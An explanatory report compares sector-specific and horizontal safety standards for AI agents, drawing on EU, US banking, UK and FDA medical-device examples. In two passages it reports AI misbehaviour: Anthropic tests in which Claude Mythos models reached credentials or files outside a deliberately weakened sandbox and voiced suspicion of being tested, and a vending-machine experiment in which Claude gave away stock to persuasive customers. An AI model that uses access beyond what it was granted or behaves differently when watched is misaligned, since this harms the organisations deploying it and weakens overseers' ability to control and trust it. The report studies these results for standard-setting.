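# Sector-Specific and Horizontal Safety Standards for AI Agents

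## What are sector standards, horizontal standards and AI agents?

A safety standard is a document that sets out what a product, or the organisation behind it, must do to count as acceptably safe. Many industries have their own, called sector standards. Medical device makers and car makers follow different ones, and US banks follow their supervisors' guidance on statistical models. Horizontal standards apply in any industry. AI agents are systems built on an AI model that plan steps and carry them out through software tools, with limited human direction. They don't fit easily into either category, because a hospital and a bank can buy the same agent. US, European and international standards bodies are now working on requirements that will apply to agents, and must decide how much should be common to all industries and how much to leave to each regulated field.

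### Laws, guidance and standards

A law binds everyone it covers. Supervisory guidance describes what the authority overseeing an industry regards as good practice. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, wrote this difference into a rule (OCC, 2021). It can take enforcement action over a breach of a regulation, but it does not punish or formally criticise a bank merely for departing from guidance.

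The members of a standards body agree the text of a technical standard by consensus. The *Standards Alliance Handbook* (2022), from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), reproduces the World Trade Organization's definition of a standard: rules, guidelines or characteristics for products and production methods, "with which compliance is not mandatory". Where compliance is mandatory, the WTO uses the term "technical regulation". *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) explains that "shall" in a standard marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "may" a permission. But "shall" binds only those who have chosen to follow the standard or are otherwise obliged to follow it.

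Contracts often make standards binding. A hospital can write a standard into its purchase terms, and a vendor that then departs from it is in breach. Buyers can do this long before any legislature acts. In the United Nations University report *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness*, Liu (2026) recommends that public bodies use procurement criteria for agents that include whether the buyer can recover after a failure and whether it can switch model suppliers.

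Supervision works less directly. Under the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, a bank faces no criticism merely for not complying, but a footnote says supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk. A bank that ignores the guidance and then loses money on a bad model is therefore in a weak position. *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Orrick, reports that both banks and their service providers relied heavily on the earlier guidance. The service providers presumably did so because their customers asked. SR 26-2 treats validating vendors' products as an important part of managing model risk, so a bank has good reason to put matching demands into its contracts.

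The European Union ties voluntary standards to law more tightly, through a mechanism called the presumption of conformity. It works in steps:

1. The European Commission sends a request to the European standards organisations, naming the legal provisions that need a standard.
2. A technical committee drafts the text. An annex maps each clause of the standard to the legal provision it supports.
3. The Commission checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.
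4. From then on, authorities presume that a product which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

Harmonised standards are standards that organisations write at the European Commission's request to support an EU law. They can shift the burden of proof away from the manufacturer, because the Commission explains that public authorities have to disprove conformity once the presumption of conformity applies. A manufacturer may still use its own method, but Bisconti and Galisai say it then has to defend that method line by line. The presumption does not remove the manufacturer's legal duty. It must also rest on a text that sets requirements rather than one that only gives guidance, according to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a brief from the Commission's Joint Research Centre. The EU's 2024 AI Act relies on this mechanism for the systems it classes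 as high-risk.

Conformity assessment is the procedure for checking a claim that a product or organisation meets a set of requirements. In the EU, it ranges from internal control, where the provider checks its own work, to a full review by an outside party. This is usually a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for the task. For high-risk AI, the assessment takes place before the product reaches the market.

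### Products, processes and management systems

Standards also differ in what they cover. A product standard sets requirements that a tester can check on the product itself, such as how hot a casing may get or how often a diagnostic program may miss a disease. A process standard covers how people make the product. It might require engineers to trace every hazard to a control and every control to a test. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes, including who is responsible, how often the organisation audits itself and what it does after a failure.

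A firm can run an orderly quality system and still sell a program with a poor error rate, because the management-system standard sets no error rate. JRC found a related problem in AI, where international standards tended to focus on the organisation that uses AI and on protecting its objectives, while the AI Act needs standards that focus on the product and on the health, safety and rights of individuals. For example, a bank's risk process built around profitable lending can overlook an applicant's interest in a fair decision. The European Commission says it requested a new quality management standard because the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard for AI, did not match those of the Act.

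### Horizontal standards, sector standards and profiles

A horizontal standard applies across all sectors. The best-known example is ISO 9001, on quality management, which a bakery and a shipyard can both follow. A sector standard covers one regulated field. IEC 62304, for instance, sets out the life-cycle processes for medical device software.

A sector profile sits between the two. It adapts a horizontal standard to one field by adding thresholds, conditions and evidence. IATF 16949 does this for the car industry, requiring parts suppliers to satisfy ISO 9001 and a list of automotive requirements. Bisconti and Galisai propose the same approach for AI. A horizontal standard on robustness would define families of tests, such as how a system behaves on data unlike its training data. A clinical profile for triage would use those tests and add a minimum sensitivity (the share of sick patients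 the system catches) and a minimum specificity (the share of healthy people it correctly clears). A rail profile could use the same tests with different thresholds.

The word "profile" is also used more loosely. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a Generative AI Profile of its risk management framework, which adapts the framework to a technology rather than a sector.

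Whether a standard is horizontal or sector-specific is separate from whether it covers a management system, a process or a product. The two classifications are easy to confuse because the best-known horizontal standards, such as ISO 9001, are mostly management-system standards. A rule that every agent's login credentials must expire within an hour would also be horizontal, but it would be a product requirement. IEC 62304 is sector-specific and covers a process.

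### The parts of an AI agent

The EU AI Act does not define "agent", as Nannini, Smith and colleagues note in *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026). The Act regulates AI systems whatever their architecture, and agents fall under its general definition of an AI system. NIST offers a working definition in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), under which an agent system consists of at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions.

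Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, illustrates the parts of an agent with a simple office task in its policy post *Trustworthy agents in practice*. An employee asks an agent to file the receipts from a business trip.

- **The model** reads the receipts and works out the next step.
- **The instructions** tell the model how to do the job, for example to flag anything over a hundred dollars.
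- **The tools** connect the model to other software. Without access to the expenses system, it can read a receipt but cannot file it.
- **The permissions** fix which actions the agent may take alone, which need a person's approval and which the software blocks.
- **The memory** holds what the agent keeps from one step, or one session, to the next, such as the company's cap on hotel prices.

Software around the model runs these parts in a loop. The agent plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person to answer a question. Engineers call this software the harness, though they differ on how much the word covers.

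The division matters to standard-setters because the model and the agent are separate objects and often come from separate companies. Nannini and colleagues point out that under the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model has different duties from the provider of an agent built on it. Testing the model alone is also not enough to assess the agent. Liu cites an early demonstration in which developers placed GPT-3.5, now a very old model, inside a loop that let it revise its work. Its score on a set of coding problems rose from 48.1% to 95.1%, higher than the stronger GPT-4 scored with a single attempt at each problem. Permissions and tools can matter as much for safety, since a well-behaved model can still do serious damage if its login gives it too much access.

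AI agents can complete increasingly long tasks. The evaluation organisation METR measures this with a "time horizon", the time humans take to complete software tasks that an AI solves with 50% probability (Fithian, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026). METR's original chart showed the leading models' horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that model capabilities relevant to AI research were still improving fast.

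The trend is more certain than any one model's time horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual spread between people, would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The gains are clearest on tasks where a computer can check the answer. The models did worse on work that calls for judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful. A 50% success rate, however long the task, is far below what a hospital would accept for a drug order.

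### One agent in three workplaces

Suppose a vendor builds an agent product on a general-purpose model from another company. It sells the product to a hospital, a bank and a software company. All three receive the same model and harness, but each connects its own tools and writes its own instructions.

| Customer | What the agent reads | What the agent does | Who suffers from an error |
|---|---|---|---|
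| Hospital | Patient records, laboratory results, the list of available drugs | Prepares medication orders and places them in a queue for a prescriber to sign | The patient |
| Bank | Loan applications, payslips, credit reports | Completes the loan file, writes to applicants for missing papers and passes the file to a loan officer | The applicant and the bank |
| Software company | Task descriptions, the company's code | Changes code, runs tests and submits the change for release | The company and the users of its software |

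Three features of this product trouble standard-setters. One is its range of uses. Product law usually classifies a product by its intended purpose, meaning the use its provider declares, and the vendor here could truthfully declare "office and technical work". Nannini and colleagues argue that the rules for an agent depend on the field in which it works, the kind of action it takes and whose rights the action affects. Its design has little bearing on which rules apply, since the vast majority of agents share the same basic pattern of a language model calling tools. Even a single customer's uses can fall under different rules. In their survey of EU rules, a finance agent that processes invoices raises mainly data protection questions, but it enters the AI Act's high-risk category once it assesses people's creditworthiness.

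Another difficulty is that an agent's output is an action. SR 26-2 defines a model as a method that turns input data into quantitative estimates, and it leaves agents out of its scope. An estimate has no effect until somebody uses it, and the bank can later compare it with what happened, whereas a letter to an applicant or a change to working code has consequences at once. NIST limited its request to agents that can make "persistent changes outside of the AI agent system itself", and it asked what methods exist for undoing unwanted actions. A standard for such agents has to cover whether the agent had permission, who approved the step and whether anyone can reverse it, none of which an accuracy score measures. It also needs a usable record. Bisconti and Galisai want the logs to show which tools the agent called, with what settings and with what result, so that investigators can reconstruct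 a failure.

An agent can also change after release. The vendor may replace the model, and a customer may connect a new tool or rewrite the instructions. Even without an update, the agent's own memory can alter its behaviour. Liu describes how changes to the stored files that hold an agent's skills or project notes shape what it does later. Bisconti and Galisai argue that a single evaluation at launch is therefore not enough, yet a full evaluation after every change could cost more than anyone will pay. They conclude that a standard has to define which changes call for a formal reassessment and which need only monitoring. In the example, a new model from the vendor might reach the hospital, the bank and the software company at the same time, while each customer's own instructions and stored notes gradually make its agent different from the other two.

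## What are the arguments for sector standards and for horizontal ones?

People who favour horizontal standards argue from the fact that a hospital, a bank and a software company can all use the same vendor's model, while people who favour sector standards argue from the fact that a mistake has different consequences for each.

Governments use both sectoral and horizontal instruments to govern AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) classifies an instrument as sectoral if it governs a field such as health or finance and includes AI provisions, and as horizontal if it is about AI itself. Ten of the twenty jurisdictions had sectoral instruments, covering nine sectors, and the other ten had only horizontal ones. The count covers governance in general rather than technical standards, but much the same arguments apply to both.

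### The case for sector standards

The argument has three premises:

1. The harm an agent can do, and the error people will tolerate from it, depend on how someone uses it.
2. Sector regulators know those uses and already hold enforcement powers.
3. Existing law already puts duties on the organisation that deploys the agent.

The conclusion is that each sector should set its own safety standards for agents, with its existing regulator in charge.

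Bisconti and Galisai make a good case for the premise about harm. A miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in a tool that supports medical diagnosis, and logs that are adequate for a retail chatbot would not be enough for a forensic audit in law enforcement. They conclude that horizontal standards cannot set meaningful performance thresholds for all sectors. Risk also depends on how people use a system. A program that predicts equipment failure does little by itself. The danger comes from how operators interpret its warnings, how they change the maintenance schedule, and whether false alarms lead them to ignore it, and testing the program alone would not reveal these effects.

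That is a strong argument for letting sectors set thresholds, but a weaker one for leaving everything else to them. Bisconti and Galisai's own scheme of sector profiles keeps the test methods horizontal. Sectors also match uses only roughly. A hospital's agent might order drugs and book meeting rooms, and booking a room is more like the same task at a bank than like ordering drugs. For some failures, tolerance barely varies between sectors. No hospital, bank or software company wants an agent to use a password that nobody gave it.

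Before the 2024 general election, British regulators assured a parliamentary committee that each could cope with the spread of AI in its own field, according to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin's briefing *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. This argument from expertise has some merit. A bank supervisor already knows what a proper loan file looks like and can demand to see one, while a new AI regulator would have to learn.

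But a regulator that knows lending doesn't necessarily know agents, and if every regulator writes its own standard, each needs its own specialists in tool permissions and agent memory. In October 2025 a witness complained of "significant gaps in regulatory capability and resourcing", according to a UK Parliament transcript. Horizontal regulation doesn't remove the shortage, however. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines the EU AI Act, a horizontal law, and concludes that governing agents takes technical expertise and investment that governments struggle to provide. The shortage is a good reason to pool specialists, but a weaker reason to prefer a particular body to write the standards.

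Existing duties have the advantage of applying now, before any new standards are written. Discrimination law, for example, covers a bank's lending decisions whether a clerk or an agent prepared the file. But these duties may fall on an organisation that can't fulfil them. The UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), found that large developers have far too much freedom to pass liability on to deployers, who often have less power and are not in the best position to spot risks. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen the existing gaps in information between the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer. A small clinic probably can't negotiate for the missing information, though a large hospital group might.

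*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares several regimes, including those of the EU, India and China, and finds that they govern an agent's actions only indirectly, through deployers' general duties, a stop button, trading controls in finance and the provider's liability for a service. None requires authorisation for each action. The paper's example is MedScan AI, which can order a confirmatory test at an Indian primary health centre without a human. MedScan AI complies with India's medical device rules and medical research guidelines, and would also comply with the EU's medical device regulation and the AI Act if its maker sold it there. Present horizontal law therefore fails to require authorisation for such actions, just as the sector rules do. A new requirement on what an agent may do alone is needed, and either kind of standard could include it.

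### Britain's reliance on existing regulators

The United Kingdom largely follows the sector approach and has no economy-wide AI statute. According to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026), it relies on existing laws and regulators in areas including data protection, competition, product safety, employment and online safety.

Britain regulates AI partly by sector and partly by type of harm. Data protection and employment law, for example, apply to hospitals and banks alike. The witnesses at a Joint Committee on Human Rights session, *Human rights and the regulation of AI* (2026), came from Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission. The last two work across all industries. An agent that unfairly hampers a loan application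 could therefore concern a financial regulator, the data protection regulator and the equality regulator at once.

Several inquiries have looked for the gaps this leaves. Before the 2024 election, the government examined whether regulators needed new powers. According to Gilbert + Tobin, the parliamentary committee that had recommended this analysis warned that the election would delay any legislation to close the gaps.

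The Joint Committee on Human Rights published the most direct criticism in September 2026, after ten sessions of oral evidence and more than 70 written submissions. It called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". Many regulators deal with some harms from AI, but no body co-ordinates their work, and the committee concluded that some people will suffer harm and get no redress. It wants a dedicated AI Bill, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses. Such testimony is good evidence that a gap exists but weaker evidence of how many people it affects.

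In November the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the country's safeguards for AI. It said the country lacks, among other things, statutory powers to access models, independent checks on safety claims, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop. The committee argued that frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, differs from conventional tools because it can serve many purposes. Most of the gaps concern the developer, often before any hospital or bank has bought anything, so a medical or financial regulator could not close them, however well it knew its field. A horizontal standard could not close them alone either. It could set the format of an incident report, but only a law or a contract can make a developer send one.

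The British government has moved slightly towards horizontal regulation. In September 2026 a spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework will "always be sufficient as AI capabilities develop", Business Quarter reported. The next month the government proposed a new clause for its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. According to *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), the clause would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their platforms. This power would be horizontal because it would apply to developers whatever sector they supply.

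A general AI law looks further off. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the deadline for a response to the committee passed with no commitments. On 2 December, Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek international agreement on safeguards before introducing dedicated legislation at home. For now, a British hospital and a British bank that buy the same agent answer to the existing regulators.

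### The case for horizontal standards

This argument has four premises:

1. Agents fail in similar ways whatever the sector.
2. Many uses of agents have no sector regulator.
3. A developer that supplies many sectors cannot meet many inconsistent rulebooks.
4. One agent may cross several sectors within a single task.

The conclusion is that one common standard should set the safety requirements for agents.

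*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) offers a strong version of the case for horizontal standards. It proposes that regulators require pre-release tests tied to standard levels of agency. These would check whether an agent stays controllable and within its set limits under adversarial conditions. Without uniform metrics, the paper argues, policymakers would have only broad categories, which could prove too strict or too lax. The paper compares its tests to stress tests in finance and crash tests for cars, but both are sector tests, which lends some support to the case for sector standards. Crash testers can agree on what a collision is and how much force a passenger can survive, but it is harder to define "controllable" for both an agent that queues drug orders and one that rewrites code.

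An experiment described by Gardhouse and colleagues is evidence that failures cross sectors. Anthropic had its model Claude run a small vending machine in an office. Claude sold metal cubes below cost, gave steep discounts to employees who asked, and offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the system did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5.

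Agents outside retail, such as those that handle loan files, could also give in to a persuasive customer. But the same system did well in one office and badly in another, which supports the argument for sector standards that a good result in one setting may not carry over to another.

### Anthropic's sandbox tests

Another general failure is reaching outside a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what an agent can access. Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and recorded how often they used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5, according to Pogorelec's (2026) Help Net Security report, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

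This failure is not specific to medicine or lending. A vendor that moved from the older model to the newer one would cut the tendency to about a twelfth in this test, which would matter to its customers in every sector. The results are good evidence for using a common test instead of having a medical regulator and a bank supervisor each design their own.

These test results are much less informative about any particular hospital. If a hospital's agent prepares a thousand medication orders a day, the 3.1% rate does not imply 31 breaches, because Anthropic weakened the sandbox on purpose and the scenarios were not a sample of hospital work. The hospital might see anywhere from no breaches to many, depending on how tightly it limits logins and whether staff share passwords. The vendor's harness and the hospital's own instructions would also change the result. Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion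 of being in a test more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

Every breach also counts equally toward the figure, whether the stray credential opens a test server at the software company, patient records at the hospital or the payments system at the bank. Whether 3.1% is low enough is therefore a question for people who know what the login gives access to. The test also doesn't cover errors that an agent makes with full permission, such as entering the wrong dose in the right form.

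Many customers will use Claude Fable 5.2, the broadly available version, which shares its underlying model with Mythos 5.2 but has stricter safeguards. According to Pogorelec, when Fable blocks a cybersecurity or biology request, Anthropic serves an answer from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 instead. A hospital's research laboratory could therefore receive some of its answers from a model with a different test record.

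### Unregulated uses, many rulebooks and mixed tasks

Neither the software company in the running example nor an office vending machine has a safety regulator of its own, so sector standards would leave such uses out unless somebody wrote a standard for them. Horizontal law can leave them out too. Most of the AI Act's obligations apply only to high-risk systems, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that agents do not necessarily count as high-risk.

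Defenders of existing regulators can answer that general law covers what sector rules leave out. In Chile, the national consumer agency issued a recommendation on AI transparency, which industry at first resisted. Chatbots on Chilean commercial sites now identify themselves as AI, according to an expert interviewed for *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*. That is an encouraging result for a mere recommendation, but anyone can check for this disclosure by opening a chat window, which wouldn't show whether an agent's permissions are too wide. Many unregulated uses are harmless, but the software company's customers may include hospitals, and a fault that its agent introduces into their software would reach patients.

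The evidence on inconsistent rulebooks is thin. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that senior executives from Meta and Microsoft gave evidence to the human rights committee in February 2026, and that technology companies told it they would welcome more harmonised standards globally. They were asking for consistency between countries, not sectors, and companies have an interest in fewer rules. The worry about inconsistent sector rules is still reasonable, because requiring a vendor to log the same tool calls in three formats for three sectors would triple the work without improving safety.

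But a horizontal standard doesn't necessarily shorten the list of obligations. A medical device maker keeps all its existing ones and may have to meet AI requirements as well. This complaint came up in the EU's dispute over machinery and medical devices. A horizontal standard saves work only if sector regulators accept the evidence produced under it.

Tasks that span sectors are the hardest case for a purely sectoral system. For example, a patient might ask a private clinic's agent to book an operation and spread the cost over a year. The agent would read the medical record, reserve the operating theatre, run a credit check and draft a loan agreement. Health rules govern some of these steps and credit rules govern others. Bisconti and Galisai warn of gaps where each authority assumes that the other is responsible for a control. Here, each might assume that the other has checked whether details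 from the medical record can leak into the credit decision.

Businesses crossed sectors long before agents existed, and a clinic that offers credit already has to follow both health and lending rules. The clinic could also stop its agent at the boundary and hand the loan to a separate system, which works well when someone has foreseen the crossing. But an agent chooses its own steps and may cross a boundary that nobody marked. Every sector needs to mark boundaries and enforce them in software, although the boundaries themselves have to be set sector by sector.

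### Predictions to test against earlier standards

Medical devices, bank models and general software all went through a version of this argument before agents arrived, so their histories can test it.

If sector regulators' knowledge is as useful as its defenders believe, sector rules should have kept up with new technology. Medical device regulators should have found workable ways to handle software that changes after approval, and bank supervisors should have extended their guidance as new kinds of model appeared. Long delays or decisions to exclude new technology would weaken the case for sector standards. The exclusion of agents from SR 26-2 seems to be evidence of this kind, though much depends on why the supervisors excluded them.

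Horizontal rules can also be slow to take effect. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Gardhouse and colleagues note that, after a delay agreed in 2026, its high-risk obligations will apply from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

If existing duties are enough, banks and hospitals should have been able to get the information they needed from vendors of earlier software. But if banks struggled to validate models they had bought, there is little reason to expect them to do better with agents, which have more parts and often more suppliers.

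Horizontal standards should be judged by a different criterion, whether they are specific enough to check. Two competent assessors who apply the same standard to the same product should reach the same verdict, and a product should fail only if something about it is unsafe. A standard does not meet this criterion if a firm can satisfy it with good paperwork even though its product is dangerous, however many sectors the standard covers.

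## What do medical device standards show about regulating software by sector?

Medical devices have their own standards, and many products need agreement from a regulator or notified body before they go on sale. If specialist regulators are better at keeping up with new technology, the evidence should appear in medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, according to MedTech Dive, and at least one of them is close to being an agent.

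### How a software device reaches patients

UpDoc is a phone app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients report their blood sugar, meals and symptoms by voice or text, and the app tells them what dose to take under a plan their clinician has set. The FDA (2025) cleared the app less than three months after the application.

The process starts with the device's intended purpose. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* for UpDoc limits the app to prescription use by adults with type 2 diabetes and excludes type 1. That statement determines almost everything else, including which hazards the maker must consider and who must take part in its tests.

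The purpose also determines the risk class. The United States has three, from Class I (low risk) to Class III (high), and UpDoc is in Class II. Most Class II devices go through a process called 510(k), in which the maker shows that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. UpDoc's maker compared it to d-Nav, an older insulin calculator without voice and chat. The FDA put both under a regulation for calculators that predict lung function, so an old category can cover quite different products. A moderate-risk product with no equivalent on the market goes through a fuller review called De Novo. In the EU, software that informs treatment decisions starts at Class IIa, where a notified body has to review it, and moves to a higher class as the possible harm grows. The AI Act adds further duties for many of the same products.

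The maker also needs a quality system that follows ISO 13485, whose current edition dates from 2016. This management-system standard grew out of ISO 9001 and covers design records, suppliers, complaints and corrective action. The FDA wrote ISO 13485 into its quality rules in 2024, and the new rules took effect in February 2026, so US device makers now have to follow a standard that began as voluntary.

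ISO 14971, last revised in 2019, covers risk management. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. The maker lists the hazards, estimates both quantities for each one, reduces the risks that are too high, and keeps checking its estimates against experience after the device is sold. The standard sets no limit on acceptable risk, so the maker chooses one and defends it to the reviewer. Even in medicine, then, much of the sector-specific judgment comes from the people who apply the standard.

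IEC 62304 covers the software life cycle, from requirements to maintenance. It sorts software by the worst harm a failure could cause:

- **Class A:** no injury is possible.
- **Class B:** a non-serious injury is possible.
- **Class C:** death or serious injury is possible.

Higher safety classes need more detailed design, testing and records. MathWorks' *IEC 62304* explains that the maker may take account of safeguards outside the software, such as a separate system that blocks dangerous doses. The maker cannot argue that the software will rarely fail, because the standard requires it to assume failure. This rule suits AI agents, since nobody can yet reliably estimate how often one will fail in a new hospital.

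The edition of IEC 62304 in force is the 2006 text with its 2015 amendment. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that the second edition was still a draft in late October 2026. The new edition would merge classes B and C, replacing the three classes with two levels, and would extend the standard from medical device software to all health software. Critical Software's *IEC 62304 Edition 2 Changes* forecasts publication in the first half of 2027 and formal adoption by regulators two to three years later. On that timetable, the first full revision would take effect more than twenty years after the original.

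The amount of clinical evidence varies widely. UpDoc's decision summary lists clinical studies as "not applicable". Its maker instead submitted software tests, a risk analysis and usability studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the critical tasks. That approach is defensible for a calculator that follows a doctor's rules and resembles an older product, but it provides little evidence of whether patients who use UpDoc end up with better blood sugar.

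After selling a device, the maker must report injuries and malfunctions, investigate complaints and correct faults. It must also approve and record every design change, whether or not the FDA needs to see it.

### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

Ordinarily a maker needs a new 510(k) for any change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that its maker wants to improve every few months, that would mean an almost constant stream of applications. The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan. The maker submits it with the original application, and it has three parts, which Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, describes:

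1. The changes the maker intends to make.
2. The methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them.
3. An assessment of their effects.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make any change within it without a new submission. A change outside the plan is subject to the ordinary test for whether a new submission is needed.

UpDoc's plan specifically allows the company to raise the maximum insulin dose a clinician can configure, add newly approved insulins, translate the app into Spanish or Mandarin, and take glucose readings from new sources. Each update has to meet conditions that a reviewer can check. It must pass every automated test, readings imported from another source must match manually entered ones exactly, and the dosing logic must stay deterministic, always giving the same dose for the same inputs.

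The FDA's policy on predetermined change control plans is the best evidence so far that a sector regulator can adapt to new technology, though it took years to develop. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) traces the policy from a discussion paper in 2019. Individual reviewers moved much faster than the FDA did in writing policy. The first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them, but the FDA did not issue its main guidance until December 2024. It published the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August.

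The plans also work only for changes a maker can foresee. UpDoc's plan doesn't list replacing its language model. To switch models, the company would have to judge whether the switch could significantly affect safety, and apply again if so.

### Evidence, recalls and reported harm

Almost all authorised AI devices came through the 510(k) route, many with little clinical evidence. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed the public summaries of 903 devices and found a clinical performance study for 505 (56%). For another 218, the summary explicitly stated that there was none. Only 41 of the 505 had a prospective study, which follows patients forward from the start, and 12 had a randomised one.

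If a public summary doesn't mention a study, the maker may still have done one. Some products also don't need a trial. For example, software that measures the volume of a heart chamber can be tested well on stored scans. But such tests can't show what clinicians do with a result, which matters a great deal for an agent that prepares or takes actions.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Patel and colleagues, 2025) found that 60 of 950 authorised devices accounted for 182 recalls, about 43% of which came within a year of authorisation. It also linked recalls to missing clinical validation. The early timing suggests that many of the faults could have been found before sale, though the link doesn't show that better studies would have prevented them.

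Recalls are also a sign that part of the system works, because someone noticed a fault, the maker knew which versions had it, and the public could see the correction. No comparable count exists for agents that hospitals use outside device regulation.

Injury reports are less useful. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined the FDA's database of adverse events for AI devices authorised from 2010 to 2023 and concluded that it was not good enough to assess whether the devices were safe and effective. A clinician who misses a tumour that a program failed to flag may never know that the program contributed, and so would not report it. 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight of AI-Enabled Medical Devices* reports that the American Hospital Association also sees gaps in how the FDA monitors AI devices after deployment.

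### Which clinical software counts as a device

Much clinical software never goes through this process. Since 2016, US law has excluded decision-support software from the definition of a device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals, and it must work with medical information, such as patient records and guidelines. It must also support a health professional's decision and let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

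In January, the FDA revised its reading of these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It used to expect exempt software to offer a range of options. According to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), it will now ease enforcement for some software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment to a professional. Tools for patients generally remain devices, according to CITI Program's outline of the guidance. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), Covington welcomes an example of a generative tool that can write clinical notes and stay exempt, but says it is uncertain how the FDA sees the full range of such tools.

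The day after publishing that guidance, the FDA withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of software devices, according to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). A sector regulator can therefore loosen its rules as well as tighten them.

### Has the FDA authorised a generative device?

Whether the FDA has authorised a generative AI-enabled device depends on what counts as one. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet done so. However, UpDoc's maker advertises its app as the first FDA-cleared medical software to use "patient-facing large language models", according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. The FDA's decision summary lists a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" but does not mention a language model.

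Both statements could be true if the FDA looks only at what determines the dose. In UpDoc, the language model handles the conversation and a fixed algorithm calculates the insulin. If a patient reports a symptom that the clinician's plan doesn't cover, the app locks and directs the patient to seek medical attention. This is a sensible design for a risky task. A bank could do the same and use a model for conversations with applicants and fixed rules for decisions about money. But because UpDoc's model doesn't determine the dose, its clearance is weak precedent for an agent that chooses its own steps.

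The same caution is evident with other products. *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (Imaging Technology News, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the FDA cleared chest X-ray software built on a foundation model, a large general model that developers adapt to particular products. The software marks suspected abnormalities on an image, so reviewers could test it much like older detection software. Software that drafts whole radiology reports has not reached clearance. *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026), a company press release, announces a designation that gives a maker closer contact with the FDA during review but does not allow it to sell the product.

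The FDA's TEMPO pilot also lets some companies collect data from real use without premarket authorisation. MedTech Dive names Limbic, whose AI voice agent provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone, as a participant.

### The FDA's questions about agents

In August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor policy. It places each software function on two axes, based on what the function does and how serious an error's consequences would be. The first axis runs from giving information, to directing the user to an action, to acting under a clinician's supervision, to acting alone. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, points out that this follows ISO 14971. Less oversight makes harm from a wrong output more likely, so the first axis stands in for the probability of harm.

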